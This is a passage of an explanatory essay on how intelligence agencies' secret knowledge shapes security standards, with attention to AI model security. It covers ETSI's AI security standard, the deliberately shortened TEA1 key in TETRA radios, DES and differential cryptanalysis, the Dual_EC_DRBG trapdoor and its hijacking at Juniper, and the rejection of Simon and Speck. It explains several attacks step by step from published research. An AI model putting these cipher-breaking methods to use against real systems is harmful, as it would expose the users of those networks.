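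So most of the softening happened inside the British government, before it submitted anything to ETSI. The government may have kept the code general because it expected a committee to object to anything stricter. Nothing in the published texts suggests that the ETSI committee removed a demanding requirement.

### What the standard requires against states

EN 304 223 contains nothing about state attackers. It uses the word "state" only for the condition of a computer system and in the name of an American government department. It also does not mention espionage, bribed employees, staff vetting or hardware tampering.

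Some of the standard's requirements would still help against a state. Developers must design systems to withstand attacks, whoever launches them, and must separate their training environments from the rest of their network. But the company decides which threats to consider and how much to spend on them. If its threat model covers criminals and curious customers but leaves out foreign intelligence services, an auditor can confirm that the threat model exists and that the company reviews it regularly, but would struggle to find a requirement that the company has broken. ETSI has a companion specification on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, but assessors can test only against the standard's requirements.

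Classification can't explain this gap. It is well known that states steal valuable technology, so the committee could have required companies with valuable models to plan for such theft without seeing any classified information.

### How a consensus committee works

ETSI has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including companies, universities and government bodies (ETSI, 2023). Members propose text, comment on each other's proposals and try to settle their differences. International standards bodies define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues from any significant group. Consensus doesn't have to be unanimous, but the committee must consider objections and try to reconcile them. ETSI's committees can vote if they can't reach consensus.

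According to ETSI, the founding members of its AI security group in 2019 included the NCSC and Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. ETSI (2020) announced on 27 January 2020 that Kate Reed of the NCSC would be first vice chair and Tieyan Li of Huawei second vice chair. The next day the British government, drawing on the NCSC's advice, barred Huawei as a high-risk supplier from the most sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks. The two organisations could still work together on AI security because the group's work did not require the NCSC to explain what it knew about Chinese espionage.

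### Can a consensus standard contain secret tradecraft?

One could argue from arrangements like this that a consensus standard cannot encode secret tradecraft at all. The argument has six premises:

1. Membership is open, including to companies from rival states.
2. The text and the reasons for it are public.
3. The committee must answer members who object.
4. Auditors without security clearances must be able to check compliance.
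5. One text must suit many different organisations.
6. Revision is slow.

The first three concern secrecy directly. The NCSC can't brief a committee on a Chinese hacking method when one of the committee's officers works for Huawei. Even if the members were friendlier, the committee's papers would still go to hundreds of people without security clearances.

An agency can use secret knowledge to shape a standard without briefing the committee, whose membership is open. As with its own guidance, it can choose what to propose based on what it secretly knows, and give an ordinary public reason for the proposal. For example, anyone can see why two-person control over model weights might stop a dishonest employee. The British case suggests that a committee may pass such a text almost unchanged.

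The method works badly when the public reason is too weak to justify the cost. Suppose the NSA wanted a standard to ban the maintenance chip from the example at the start. The manufacturer could join the committee and ask for evidence, and its customers would ask why they should replace thousands of working servers. If the NSA didn't answer, the committee would have good grounds to refuse. ISO, the international standards body, rejected two NSA ciphers after the agency failed to satisfy members' questions about their design. Secret knowledge is most useful when it justifies an expensive measure that nobody else would have thought of, but a committee is least likely to accept that kind of measure on trust.

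An auditor can check a precise instruction without knowing the reason for it, as with the maintenance chip. Such an instruction is also easier to check than a duty to "put proportionate protections in place". The premise about auditors therefore excludes only secret requirements, which an auditor without a clearance could not check.

The need to suit many organisations is unrelated to secrecy. EN 304 223 applies to any business in any sector that creates or adapts an AI model, and to individuals who do so. It covers both a two-person firm that adapts a free model to sort invoices and a company training a frontier model. Even if intelligence agencies published everything they know, the committee would still have to write for both, and would still be tempted to use the word "proportionate". It could instead set several levels of protection, with the strictest reserved for the most valuable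 models, so this premise describes a common habit of baseline standards more than a fixed limit.

The standards process would also be slow even if nothing were secret. Two years passed between the guidelines and the European standard, and 34 months between the guidelines and the deadline for national adoption. The standard doesn't mention AI agents, which the Five Eyes agencies covered in separate guidance in April 2026. A committee this slow can't keep up with a hacking group's changing file names, but it can set lasting requirements, such as separating the people who run servers from the people who monitor them.

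The six premises therefore make it hard, but not impossible, to put detailed or surprising secret knowledge into a standard. We can't tell from the history of EN 304 223 whether it can be done, because nothing in its requirements suggests that they came from secret knowledge. An older ETSI standard is a better test.

### TETRA, a public standard with secret ciphers

Terrestrial Trunked Radio (TETRA) is a standard for the radios that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use. ETSI developed it in the 1990s, and more than 120 countries have dedicated TETRA networks. Most of the standard was public from the beginning, but its four original encryption algorithms, TEA1 to TEA4, were secret. European emergency services could use TEA2, and those elsewhere could use TEA3 if export authorities agreed. TEA1 was for general use around the world, including in pipelines and electricity grids.

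ETSI published the rules for obtaining TEA1 but kept the algorithm confidential. Under ETSI's *Rules for the management of the TETRA standard encryption algorithms* (2016), only companies that made TETRA equipment, its components or simulators for testing it could apply. An approved company received numbered paper copies by registered post. It had to promise not to copy them, disclose their contents or publish any analysis that might reveal how TEA1 worked. It also had to design its radios so that nobody could extract the algorithm.

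Anyone could request test data consisting of inputs to the TEA1 algorithm and the correct outputs. An engineer could use this data to check that a radio implemented TEA1 correctly, but not whether TEA1 was secure.

The secrecy extended to the committee responsible for the standard. Its chair, Brian Murgatroyd, told the journalist Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that a separate ETSI group of cryptographers, SAGE, had produced the algorithms, and that some of its members at the time were from governments. "We were just given those algorithms", he said. The TETRA group learned that TEA1 had a shortened key only when SAGE delivered the algorithm.

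Crypto Museum's *TEA1* adds that the Dutch company Philips Crypto developed the algorithm for SAGE in 1996 and 1997. Cees Jansen, one of the developers, told the museum that TEA1 needed the shortened key to get export approval, and that the specification showed it clearly. Manufacturers who had signed the confidentiality agreement could therefore see the weakness, but their customers could not.

At least one government also knew something about the weak encryption. Hackaday's *Did TETRA have a backdoor hidden in encrypted police and military radios* (2023) cites a leaked 2006 American diplomatic cable about a proposed export of Italian TETRA radios to Iran. The cable put the strength of the radios' encryption at "less than 40-bits".

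### How researchers found the short key

Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe in *All cops are broadcasting* how they extracted the algorithms without signing anything. They bought a common Motorola radio whose software contained the algorithms in encrypted form. An error in the radio's command interface let them run their own code on its main processor. The radio didn't enforce memory protection between its processors, so they then took over a second one, which handled the encryption.

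The key was in a protected area of that processor that they still couldn't read. But they could remove parts of a lookup table from the processor's fast memory. Decryption then took slightly longer whenever it needed one of the missing parts. By measuring these delays over thousands of attempts, they worked out the key, decrypted the software and read the algorithms.

A TEA1 key has 80 bits, or ten bytes. When a radio starts to encrypt, it feeds these bytes one at a time into a register that holds four. It combines each new byte with the register's contents, looks up the result in a table and puts that value into the register, pushing out an older byte. After ten steps, 32 bits remain. Everything TEA1 does afterwards depends on those 32 bits and on the message's position in the radio's timetable, which the network broadcasts openly.

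An attacker can therefore ignore the original key and guess the contents of the register. The researchers could recognise a correct guess because TETRA networks send some messages several times. Each copy looks different when encrypted, but a correct guess decrypts them all to the same text.

A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so the search effort is:

- for 80 bits, 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24 keys
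- for 32 bits, 2^32, or about 4.3 × 10^9 keys
- the ratio between them, 2^80 ÷ 2^32 = 2^48, or about 2.8 × 10^14

The shortened key makes the search about 280 trillion times easier. Meijer and colleagues tried every 32-bit value in about 52 seconds on one graphics card, a 2016 model. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take roughly 460 million years. An eavesdropper who finds the right value can read live traffic, read old recordings that used the same key, and encrypt forged messages.

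### ETSI's response

When the researchers announced their results in July 2023, ETSI (2023) responded that it had specified TETRA's security "together with national security agencies" and that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption. It did not consider this a "backdoor". It said that the researchers had found no weaknesses in the TEA2 and TEA3 algorithms, and that it knew of no attacks on working networks. Users of TEA1 could protect themselves by adding end-to-end encryption, a second layer between the sender's radio and the receiver's.

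Murgatroyd gave Zetter much the same account. He said a version of TEA1 with the full strength of an 80-bit key "wouldn't be exportable", and he assumed that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. According to Crypto Museum, the researchers responded by breaking TEA1 on a laptop from 1998.

Export controls plausibly explain why the key was short, since several Western governments restricted strong encryption in the 1990s, but they don't explain why ETSI let customers believe it was long. A public 32-bit cipher would have been just as exportable, and a power company could have decided whether to rely on it. An ETSI spokeswoman told Zetter that manufacturers knew about the reduction and could have told customers how to compensate for it. But the 2016 agreement forbade manufacturers to pass on anything in the specification without written permission, and that restriction appears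 to cover the key's effective length.

ETSI had already released three new algorithms, TEA5 to TEA7, in October 2022, and had also kept them secret. Murgatroyd said it did so on the "strong recommendation" of governments. He accepted that ETSI could publish them if it wanted to, and when Zetter asked why it didn't, he said he didn't know.

The committee changed its mind within three months. Zetter reported in *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* that customers, security experts and some of ETSI's own members had criticised the secrecy, and that about 30 member organisations then agreed unanimously to publish. That November, ETSI announced that it would release all seven algorithms and the specifications for managing keys, now arguing that public scrutiny allows people to find and fix flaws "before widespread deployment occurs". Governments took part in the meeting,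 so either they had changed their advice or they no longer thought it worth defending.

### What secrecy cost TETRA's users

TETRA shows that a consensus body can include secret material in a standard. To do this, ETSI suspended its usual practices for one part of the text. Only manufacturers could read that part, nobody who read it could publish an analysis, and the responsible committee could not question the design before it was finished.

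The secret in TEA1 was a weakness, while the claim about tradecraft is that secret knowledge can make a standard stronger. The same procedure could produce that result too. Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in the TEA2 cipher, which European police had received under similar confidentiality. But before 2023, a police force with TEA2 and a pipeline operator with TEA1 had much the same evidence about their radios, namely that ETSI had approved an algorithm with an 80-bit key. The police force had good encryption and the pipeline operator had almost none, but neither could find out how strong its own encryption was.

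TEA3 shows how hard it is to judge an agency's assurance from outside. The researchers noticed that its lookup table gives the same output for two different inputs, which is very unusual in a sound cipher. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers about it. He said they told him it didn't weaken TEA3 and "obviously didn't go into any more detail than that". When Zetter objected that government cryptographers would say this whether or not it was true, he replied that he couldn't second-guess their motives. Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, examined the table independently and couldn't see a way to exploit it either.

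A later study, *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3*, also found that the part of the cipher that processes the 80-bit key splits into two 40-bit halves. This at first looks like a deliberate weakness, but the researchers couldn't turn it into a practical attack. The British assurance seems to have been correct. Outsiders could test it only because somebody had broken the secrecy that, according to Zetter, the British government had recommended. The same study describes TEA4 and TEA7 as obviously weakened. TEA7 dates from 2022, so ETSI was still producing weak ciphers in secret 25 years after TEA1.

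Secrecy also helped keep unintended flaws from being found. Meijer and colleagues found that an attacker could make a radio reuse old encryption by sending it false time signals, whichever algorithm the radio used. They could have discovered this from the public part of the standard, but they suspect that researchers stayed away because so much of the rest was secret. Murgatroyd argued that every flaw except the one in TEA1 lay in the public protocol, not the secret algorithms. That is true of the time-signal flaw, but Meijer and colleagues say that the flaws in how TETRA hides radios' identities and sets up session keys can be seen only with the secret specifications.

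The confidentiality agreements mostly restrained people who respected contracts, and the secrecy probably did little to stop capable attackers. A foreign intelligence service could steal a specification from any approved manufacturer or extract it from one of millions of radios, as three Dutch researchers eventually did. Cryptographers in Bochum had already received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and noticed the short key, but did not intend to publish. Hytera, a Chinese manufacturer of TETRA radios, would also have needed the specification of any algorithm it built into them.

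ETSI's suggested remedy had a similar problem. *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, by Schneier, reports that in 2025 the same Dutch researchers examined a device with end-to-end encryption of a kind that ETSI had endorsed. The device reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits, which cuts the number of possible keys by a factor of 2^72, or nearly five sextillion. According to heise's *Digital public authority radio*, this reduction was also apparently made for export reasons, and customers had not been clearly told about it. A power company that followed ETSI's advice in 2023 could therefore have replaced one hidden short key with another, though a 56-bit key takes about 17 million times as long to search as a 32-bit one.

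### What a committee can do with secrets

One of two realistic ways for a committee to benefit from secret knowledge is to adopt a public requirement whose full justification only some members know. Companies can then read the requirement and auditors can check it, but the committee has to accept an incomplete reason for it. The requirement is also easy to lose later, because an editor who doesn't know why a sentence matters may shorten it or replace a precise instruction with "proportionate protections", and the agency can't object effectively without revealing what it knows. Between 2023 and 2025, somebody in the British government dropped the NCSC's warning about growing threats, perhaps just to save space.

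The other choice is a confidential annex, as with TETRA. This can contain details that no public text could, and a government can insist on them without persuading the whole committee. But users have to trust people they can't question, who may have designed the annex to protect them or to spy on them. Independent researchers could reduce that risk if the committee let them examine the annex and publish their conclusions. Murgatroyd told Zetter that he saw nothing wrong with such reviews, provided the researchers kept the algorithms secret.

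A confidential annex would work less well for most AI security measures than it did for a cipher. A manufacturer can build a secret cipher into a radio without telling the police officers who use it how it works. But a company can't disconnect a maintenance chip or change how it vets administrators unless its staff know what to do. Every company that had to comply would need to show the annex to its engineers, suppliers and auditors, so many more people would read it than ever signed for a numbered copy of TEA1.

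## What the NSA changed in public encryption standards

The US government published its encryption standards in full, unlike the TETRA ciphers, which users could not read. But a few numbers in the US standards drew on the NSA's secret knowledge, and nobody explained them. Such numbers strengthened the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977. In Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006, they very probably gave the NSA a way to decrypt other people's traffic.

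### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could record a payout message and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM developed a cipher and submitted it to the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called. The Bureau consulted the NSA and adopted a version of the cipher in 1977.

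DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, splitting them into two halves and mixing the halves in sixteen rounds. Each round combines one half with part of the secret key, passes the result through eight substitution tables called S-boxes, shuffles the output and adds it to the other half. Each S-box replaces six bits with four. The S-boxes matter most because every other step is linear. Without them, an attacker could write the whole cipher as a set of linear equations and solve for the key. The Bureau published all 512 entries in the tables but not the reasons for choosing them.

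The NSA influenced the length of the key and, less clearly, the S-boxes. IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, had a 128-bit key, and IBM first proposed 64 bits for DES. The final version had 56, which cut the work of trying every key by a factor of 256 compared with 64. According to the NSA's own declassified history, the agency had wanted 48 bits and compromised. Two experts interpreted the cut differently after examining NIST's work for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, knew of no technical reason for it and thought it might be an early sign of the NSA's "mixed motives". Steven Lipner of Microsoft noted that the shorter key also made DES easier to build into the chips of the time.

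Accounts of the S-boxes differ too. Felten credits the NSA with improving them. Coppersmith (1994), who was on the IBM team, credits that team in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* and says only that the NSA gave technical advice. The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that the NSA had indirectly assisted with the S-boxes. At the time, many people outside IBM and the government suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in them.

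### A small example of differential cryptanalysis

The secret reason for the S-boxes was an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and studies what happens to the difference. A toy cipher with three-bit messages is enough to show the idea. It has two secret three-bit keys, *a* and *b*, and one public S-box, *S*:

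| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 101 | 111 | 001 | 011 | 100 | 000 | 010 | 110 |

To encrypt a message *m*, the cipher computes

*c* = *S*(*m* ⊕ *a*) ⊕ *b*

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Suppose the keys *a* and *b* are 110 and 011, and the attacker knows neither. There are 64 possible combinations of keys.

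1. The attacker has the messages 000 and 001 encrypted, and receives 001 and 101. The messages differ by 001. Since *a* changes both in the same way, the two inputs to the S-box also differ by 001, whatever *a* is. In the same way *b* cancels out at the other end, so the S-box's outputs differ by 001 ⊕ 101 = 100.
2. The attacker looks in the table for inputs that differ by 001 and whose outputs differ by 100. There are two such pairs, 100 with 101 and 110 with 111. Because the first message was 000, its input to the S-box was *a* itself. So *a* must be 100, 101, 110 or 111.
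3. The attacker has a third message, 100, encrypted and receives 010. This message differs from the first by 100, and the ciphertexts differ by 011. Only the inputs 010 and 110 fit, so *a* must be 110.
4. The first ciphertext now gives the other key: *b* = 001 ⊕ *S*(110) = 001 ⊕ 010 = 011.

In a cipher with many rounds, the attacker can't see the intermediate differences and has to guess them. The toy S-box turns an input difference of 001 into 100 for half of all pairs. If a cipher had sixteen rounds and the attacker's best guess were right half the time in each, all sixteen guesses would be right for about one pair in 2^16, or 65,536. An attacker with a few hundred thousand pairs would get several such pairs and could work backwards from them to the key. A designer who knows about the attack will choose S-boxes that make differences hard to predict, and connect them so that every difference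 passes through many of them.

### What IBM knew in 1974

*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) made the attack widely known. Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to fifteen rounds faster than by trying every key. They later did the same for the full sixteen-round cipher, but according to their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, that attack required 2^47 messages chosen by the attacker. The S-boxes resisted the attack far better than random tables would have, which suggested that somebody had known about it in the 1970s.

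Coppersmith confirmed this in 1994. IBM's designers had known the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". He published the rules they had followed, among them these:

- Changing a single input bit of an S-box must change two or more of its output bits.
- For any given input difference, no more than eight of the 32 possible pairs may produce the same output difference, so the attacker's guess at any one S-box is right at most a quarter of the time.
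- The four output bits of each S-box must affect six different S-boxes in the next round.

The designers also found the path that would suit an attacker best, which runs through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. They arranged the S-boxes to make its chance of success as small as they could, and got it down to 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir used the same path. They needed it to hold over twelve rounds, which means six successes in a row:

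(8,192 ÷ 35)^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 ≈ 2^47.2

The attacker has to get the target's own machine to encrypt that many messages, which would take about forty years at a megabyte per second. Trying all 2^56 keys takes more steps, but the attacker can do it on his own computers. Coppersmith therefore considered the new attack infeasible in practice.

He explained the long silence by saying that publishing the rules would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. He wrote that IBM's designers kept quiet "after discussions with NSA", but did not say who decided this. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* cites the journalist Steven Levy's account that the NSA asked IBM to keep the method secret.

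Because differential cryptanalysis was kept secret, other designers did not know to defend against it. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s, and differential methods broke successive versions of it. Lipner points out that Lucifer with its original S-boxes, despite its 128-bit key, was considerably weaker than a 56-bit cipher against anyone who knew the attack. A customer who distrusted the NSA's S-boxes and chose a cipher with a longer key might have had less protection against the NSA.

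IBM's secret knowledge had gaps. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which uses simple equations that hold for an S-box slightly more or less often than chance. The attack needs about 2^43 messages, a sixteenth as many as the differential attack, and the attacker has to know them but doesn't have to choose them. Coppersmith described another rule that would have made DES more resistant, but did not remember the team using it. Nobody outside the NSA can say whether the agency knew of linear cryptanalysis in 1974 and kept it from IBM.

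The short key finally made DES unsafe. In 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, warned that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 88 billion keys a second. It could have tried every key in nine and a half days, and it found the key to a test message in 56 hours.

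The search took hours, and by luck it had to try only about a quarter of the keys. The short key had been a visible weakness from the start, while the hidden change had made the cipher stronger. The two changes may have served one purpose. A cipher with a short key and no shortcuts for breaking it is safe from everyone except those who can afford the largest computers, which in the 1970s meant the NSA before anyone else.

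### How the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG works

Encryption needs random numbers, especially for keys. A computer gathers a little real randomness and uses a program called a generator to produce many more numbers from it. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. At each step, it computes an output from the state and then updates the state. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output, including any keys. Some outputs are normally public, because two computers opening a secure connection first send each other random numbers unencrypted.

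Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and so multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying is quick, but there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to go back from *Q* and *sQ* to *s*. If *x*( ) stands for a point's horizontal coordinate and *s*₁ is the current state, then

output: *r*₁ = *x*(*s*₁*Q*)

next state: *s*₂ = *x*(*s*₁*P*)

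Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. An eavesdropper with this number takes the output *r*₁ and uses the curve's equation to recover the point *R* = *s*₁*Q*. (There are two possible points, but both lead to the same result.) Then

*dR* = *ds*₁*Q* = *s*₁(*dQ*) = *s*₁*P*

The horizontal coordinate of *s*₁*P* is the next state, *s*₂, so the eavesdropper can run the generator forward. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but the eavesdropper needs to try at most 65,536 (2^16) possibilities to recover them.

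To illustrate with ordinary numbers, let *Q* be 7 and *d* be 5, so that *P* is 35, and let the state be 12. The output is 12 × 7 = 84 and the next state is 12 × 35 = 420. The eavesdropper can multiply the output by *d* to get the next state, 84 × 5 = 420, without finding the 12. Anyone could find the 12 by dividing 84 by 7, but nobody else knows how to do the corresponding division on the curve.

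A suitable *d* exists for any two points the standard could have used, but examining *P* and *Q* doesn't reveal whether anyone knows it.

### The warnings before 2013

The NSA supplied the generator and its points. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, used documents obtained by journalists and campaigners to reconstruct what followed. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, emailed Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, to ask where *Q* came from. Johnson answered that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that *Q* could have been generated so that nobody had the private key, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said ten years later that he had not understood why this mattered.

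Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom had found the trapdoor by January 2005 and applied for patents on using and avoiding it. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the NSA knew of the problem by 2005 at the latest. When the question came up in the American committee drafting a parallel standard, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

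NIST added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points. But it recommended the NSA's points, and a product that used any others could not pass NIST's certification, which many government buyers require. A second problem emerged in 2006, when researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the generator's outputs were not properly random. Discarding more bits from each output would have corrected this and also closed the trapdoor. The NSA said the correction was unnecessary, and NIST published the standard without it that June.

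Dual_EC_DRBG was also included in ISO's 2005 international standard on random number generators. In 2003 an ISO committee had a draft without it, which 19 of the 24 voting countries approved. The United States objected to the whole draft and attached 153 pages to replace it.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, gave a short talk at the field's main conference. In their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual*, they set out the equations and objected that the standard did not explain how *Q* had been derived. They did not accuse anyone of knowing the secret number. When the security writer Bruce Schneier then advised people never to use the generator, NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone knew the number and would not withdraw the algorithm.

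### The disclosures and NIST's review

In September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on classified documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and influence standards. According to the Times, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness the two Microsoft researchers found. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE, RSA's encryption software for developers. That helps explain why companies still used a generator thousands of times slower than its rivals.

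Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive side, gave a more innocent account in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to adopt something so slow and "ugly", and was happy for others to choose their own points. He also said nobody had shown that the attack worked in real life. Bernstein, his colleagues and others had already tested it. They did not know the NSA's *d*, so they replaced the points in several products with their own. Using a small research cluster, they recovered the generator's state from a secure web connection in under three seconds for one version of BSAFE and in about an hour for another. George's account also does not explain the payment to RSA or the instruction to Johnson not to discuss a safer way of choosing *Q*.

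NIST advised against the generator within days of the first reports and later removed it from the standard. It also asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology for an outside review. Felten, one of the reviewers, concluded that a trapdoor was highly likely and that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. NIST had no elliptic-curve experts on staff and had deferred to the NSA. One NIST employee told the reviewers that the institute had asked whether the generator contained a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether a standard should include any algorithm that might contain one.

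US law requires NIST to consult the NSA. The reviewers did not want to end this, but they wanted NIST to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. For that, they wanted it to have more cryptographers of its own and keep a written record of how it dealt with each objection. Felten also examined the agreement between the two agencies. The 1989 version had let either agency take a disputed standard to cabinet level and block it in the meantime, which he thought improper if it amounted to a veto. A 2010 revision had dropped that clause. NIST included many of the recommendations in new procedures completed in March 2016. Staffing was harder to fix. The committee's chairman called its demands on such a small institute "mission impossible", as FCW reported in *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

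### How intruders took over Juniper's generator

NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", is the NSA's term for a trapdoor that only its maker can open, which might therefore seem an acceptable risk to the maker's own country. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) examines a case in which that exclusivity failed.

Juniper Networks sells devices that encrypt the connections between a company's offices. In 2008 it added Dual_EC_DRBG to their software, with its own *Q*. It intended to pass the output through a second, older generator, which would have made the trapdoor useless. But two parts of the program shared a counter by mistake. The counter had always passed its limit before the second generator was due to run, so the program skipped that step and used the raw output. In the same release, Juniper lengthened the random number that a device sends openly at the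 start of a connection from 20 bytes to 32, which is more than the roughly 26 bytes the attack needs.

In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced *Q* with another point. Anyone who knew the matching *d* could then decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper distributed the altered software until it found the change in December 2015. Bloomberg News reported in 2021 that the intruders belonged to a group linked to the Chinese government, and that Juniper had added the generator because the Pentagon insisted on it.

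Tests could not have exposed the change, because the output looks equally random with either point to anyone who doesn't know *d*. A testing laboratory had certified the devices without noticing that the second generator never ran. Checkoway and colleagues bought a device, installed their own *Q* and decrypted its connections from recorded traffic. Juniper first tried to fix the problem by restoring its earlier *Q*, whose origin it has never explained. It promised to remove the generator only after press coverage.

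The trapdoor was already there, so the intruders only had to change who could use it. They did not have to solve any mathematical problem or steal the NSA's secret number.

### Simon and Speck

In June 2013, three months before the reports on Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA published two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with very little computing power. The next year it began trying to add them to an ISO standard, and its employees edited the proposal.

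The designers had not published which attacks they had tried or how they had chosen the number of rounds. More rounds make a cipher slower but safer. Cryptographers measure the safety margin as the share of rounds that the best known attack can't reach. Under pressure, the designers released an explanation in 2017 that put the average margin at about 30%. Committee members recalculated it from the designers' own figures and got between 12.5% and 27.8% for all but the smallest version of Simon, and no more than 18.2% for Speck. The designers then halved one of the estimates used in this calculation, saying that their original estimate had been too cautious.

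The committee also asked whether the NSA had known, when it released the ciphers, of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The designers refused to answer either question. An honest agency might also have refused, since answering would have shown how far ahead of the public it was and made any later refusal look like an admission. But the committee could not tell whether the designers were being cautious or hiding something. One NSA representative called Dual_EC_DRBG "the elephant in the room", said that the agency had apologised, and asked everyone to move on.

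Experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all countries friendly to the United States, feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them, according to *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a Reuters story published by iTnews. The agency withdrew all but the strongest versions. In each of three ballots, 14 or 15 countries voted for the proposal and seven or eight against, but it reached the necessary two-thirds only once. In April 2018 the committee cancelled it by eight votes to four, with four abstentions.

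By then, outside cryptographers had studied the ciphers for almost five years without breaking the full version of either. The committee said its decision was not a judgement on their security. A different ISO committee adopted them for radio tags, such as those attached to goods in shops and warehouses. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* announced these standards in November 2018, and ISO/IEC confirmed the one for Simon in 2024. Distrust of the NSA may therefore have kept two sound ciphers out of the main standard, though it did not exclude the agency altogether.

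### Why an improvement and a trapdoor look alike

A cryptographer who studied DES in 1977 and Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 would have had much the same evidence about each. Both algorithms were public, both contained unexplained constants, and the NSA, which both gathers intelligence and protects communications, had been involved in both. If anything, DES looked more suspicious, because a Stanford team had found patterns in its S-boxes in 1976, while the point *Q* in Dual_EC_DRBG looked like any other point on the curve. The S-box patterns turned out to come from the design rules that made the S-boxes strong.

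The NSA's record doesn't settle such cases either. The agency also changed NIST's Secure Hash Algorithm in the 1990s, with hardly any explanation, and academics later found an attack on the original version that the change had prevented. An outsider who judged the agency by DES and the hash algorithm would have trusted *Q* in 2006, and one who judged it by *Q* would have rejected Simon and Speck.

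In 2006, NIST should have asked whether an algorithm *could* have a trapdoor, which outsiders can answer. But a rule that keeps out harmful secrets will also keep out some useful ones. In 1977, no outsider could have ruled out a trapdoor in the S-boxes, so a strict committee would have rejected them too, and might have replaced them with tables that were much easier to break.

### Remedies, and which of them suit AI

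Some numbers in a standard are arbitrary. Any *Q* would have worked as long as nobody knew *d*, and NIST could have derived one from a public seed in what Felten calls a public "ceremony". But whoever picks the seed still has some influence. The NSA supplied the seeds for the elliptic curves in NIST's digital signature standard. NIST has verified that the curves follow from the seeds, but can't say how many seeds the NSA tried. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency would have needed about a million attempts to find such a curve. Taking the seed from a lottery drawn after everyone has agreed on the procedure would prevent this.

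Choosing the S-boxes by public draw would have badly weakened DES, because random S-boxes are weak. A public draw works where every value is equally good, so it cannot replace secret knowledge of which values are better. It is of little use in AI security, since a rule such as requiring two people to approve access to model weights contains no values to draw at random. At most, an auditor could use a public draw to choose which servers to inspect, so that neither the company nor an agency could steer the inspection.

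Publishing the design criteria would transfer better to AI security. IBM could have published its limit of eight pairs in 32, and anyone could have checked the tables against it in an afternoon, but a good cryptographer would soon have worked out the attack. Criteria for AI security can be much broader than the attack behind them. In the invented example of a foreign service stealing weights through a maintenance chip, a standard could require that no component able to read a server's memory has its own connection to an outside network. Engineers can understand and test that rule, and it doesn't identify a particular chip. Following it would cost the company more, because it must deal with every component of that kind and not just the dangerous one.

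Felten's broader advice was to make trapdoors technically impossible, for instance by passing a generator's output through a one-way function. For an AI security measure, a company can ask what harm it would do if the agency recommending it were dishonest. Disconnecting a chip or requiring a second signature might waste money but would be unlikely to let an intruder in, while a monitoring program that can read every server might. The company should be free to choose a different monitoring product and still pass its audit. NIST's certification rules took that kind of freedom away from users who wanted their own *Q*.

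An agency could also deposit a sealed explanation when it gives its advice, publish the document's cryptographic hash, and release the explanation later. Readers could then confirm that the agency had not invented its reasons afterwards. This would work as well for AI as for ciphers. But DES's users waited seventeen years for Coppersmith's paper, and a company that doubted an agency's advice for that long could have its weights stolen in the meantime.

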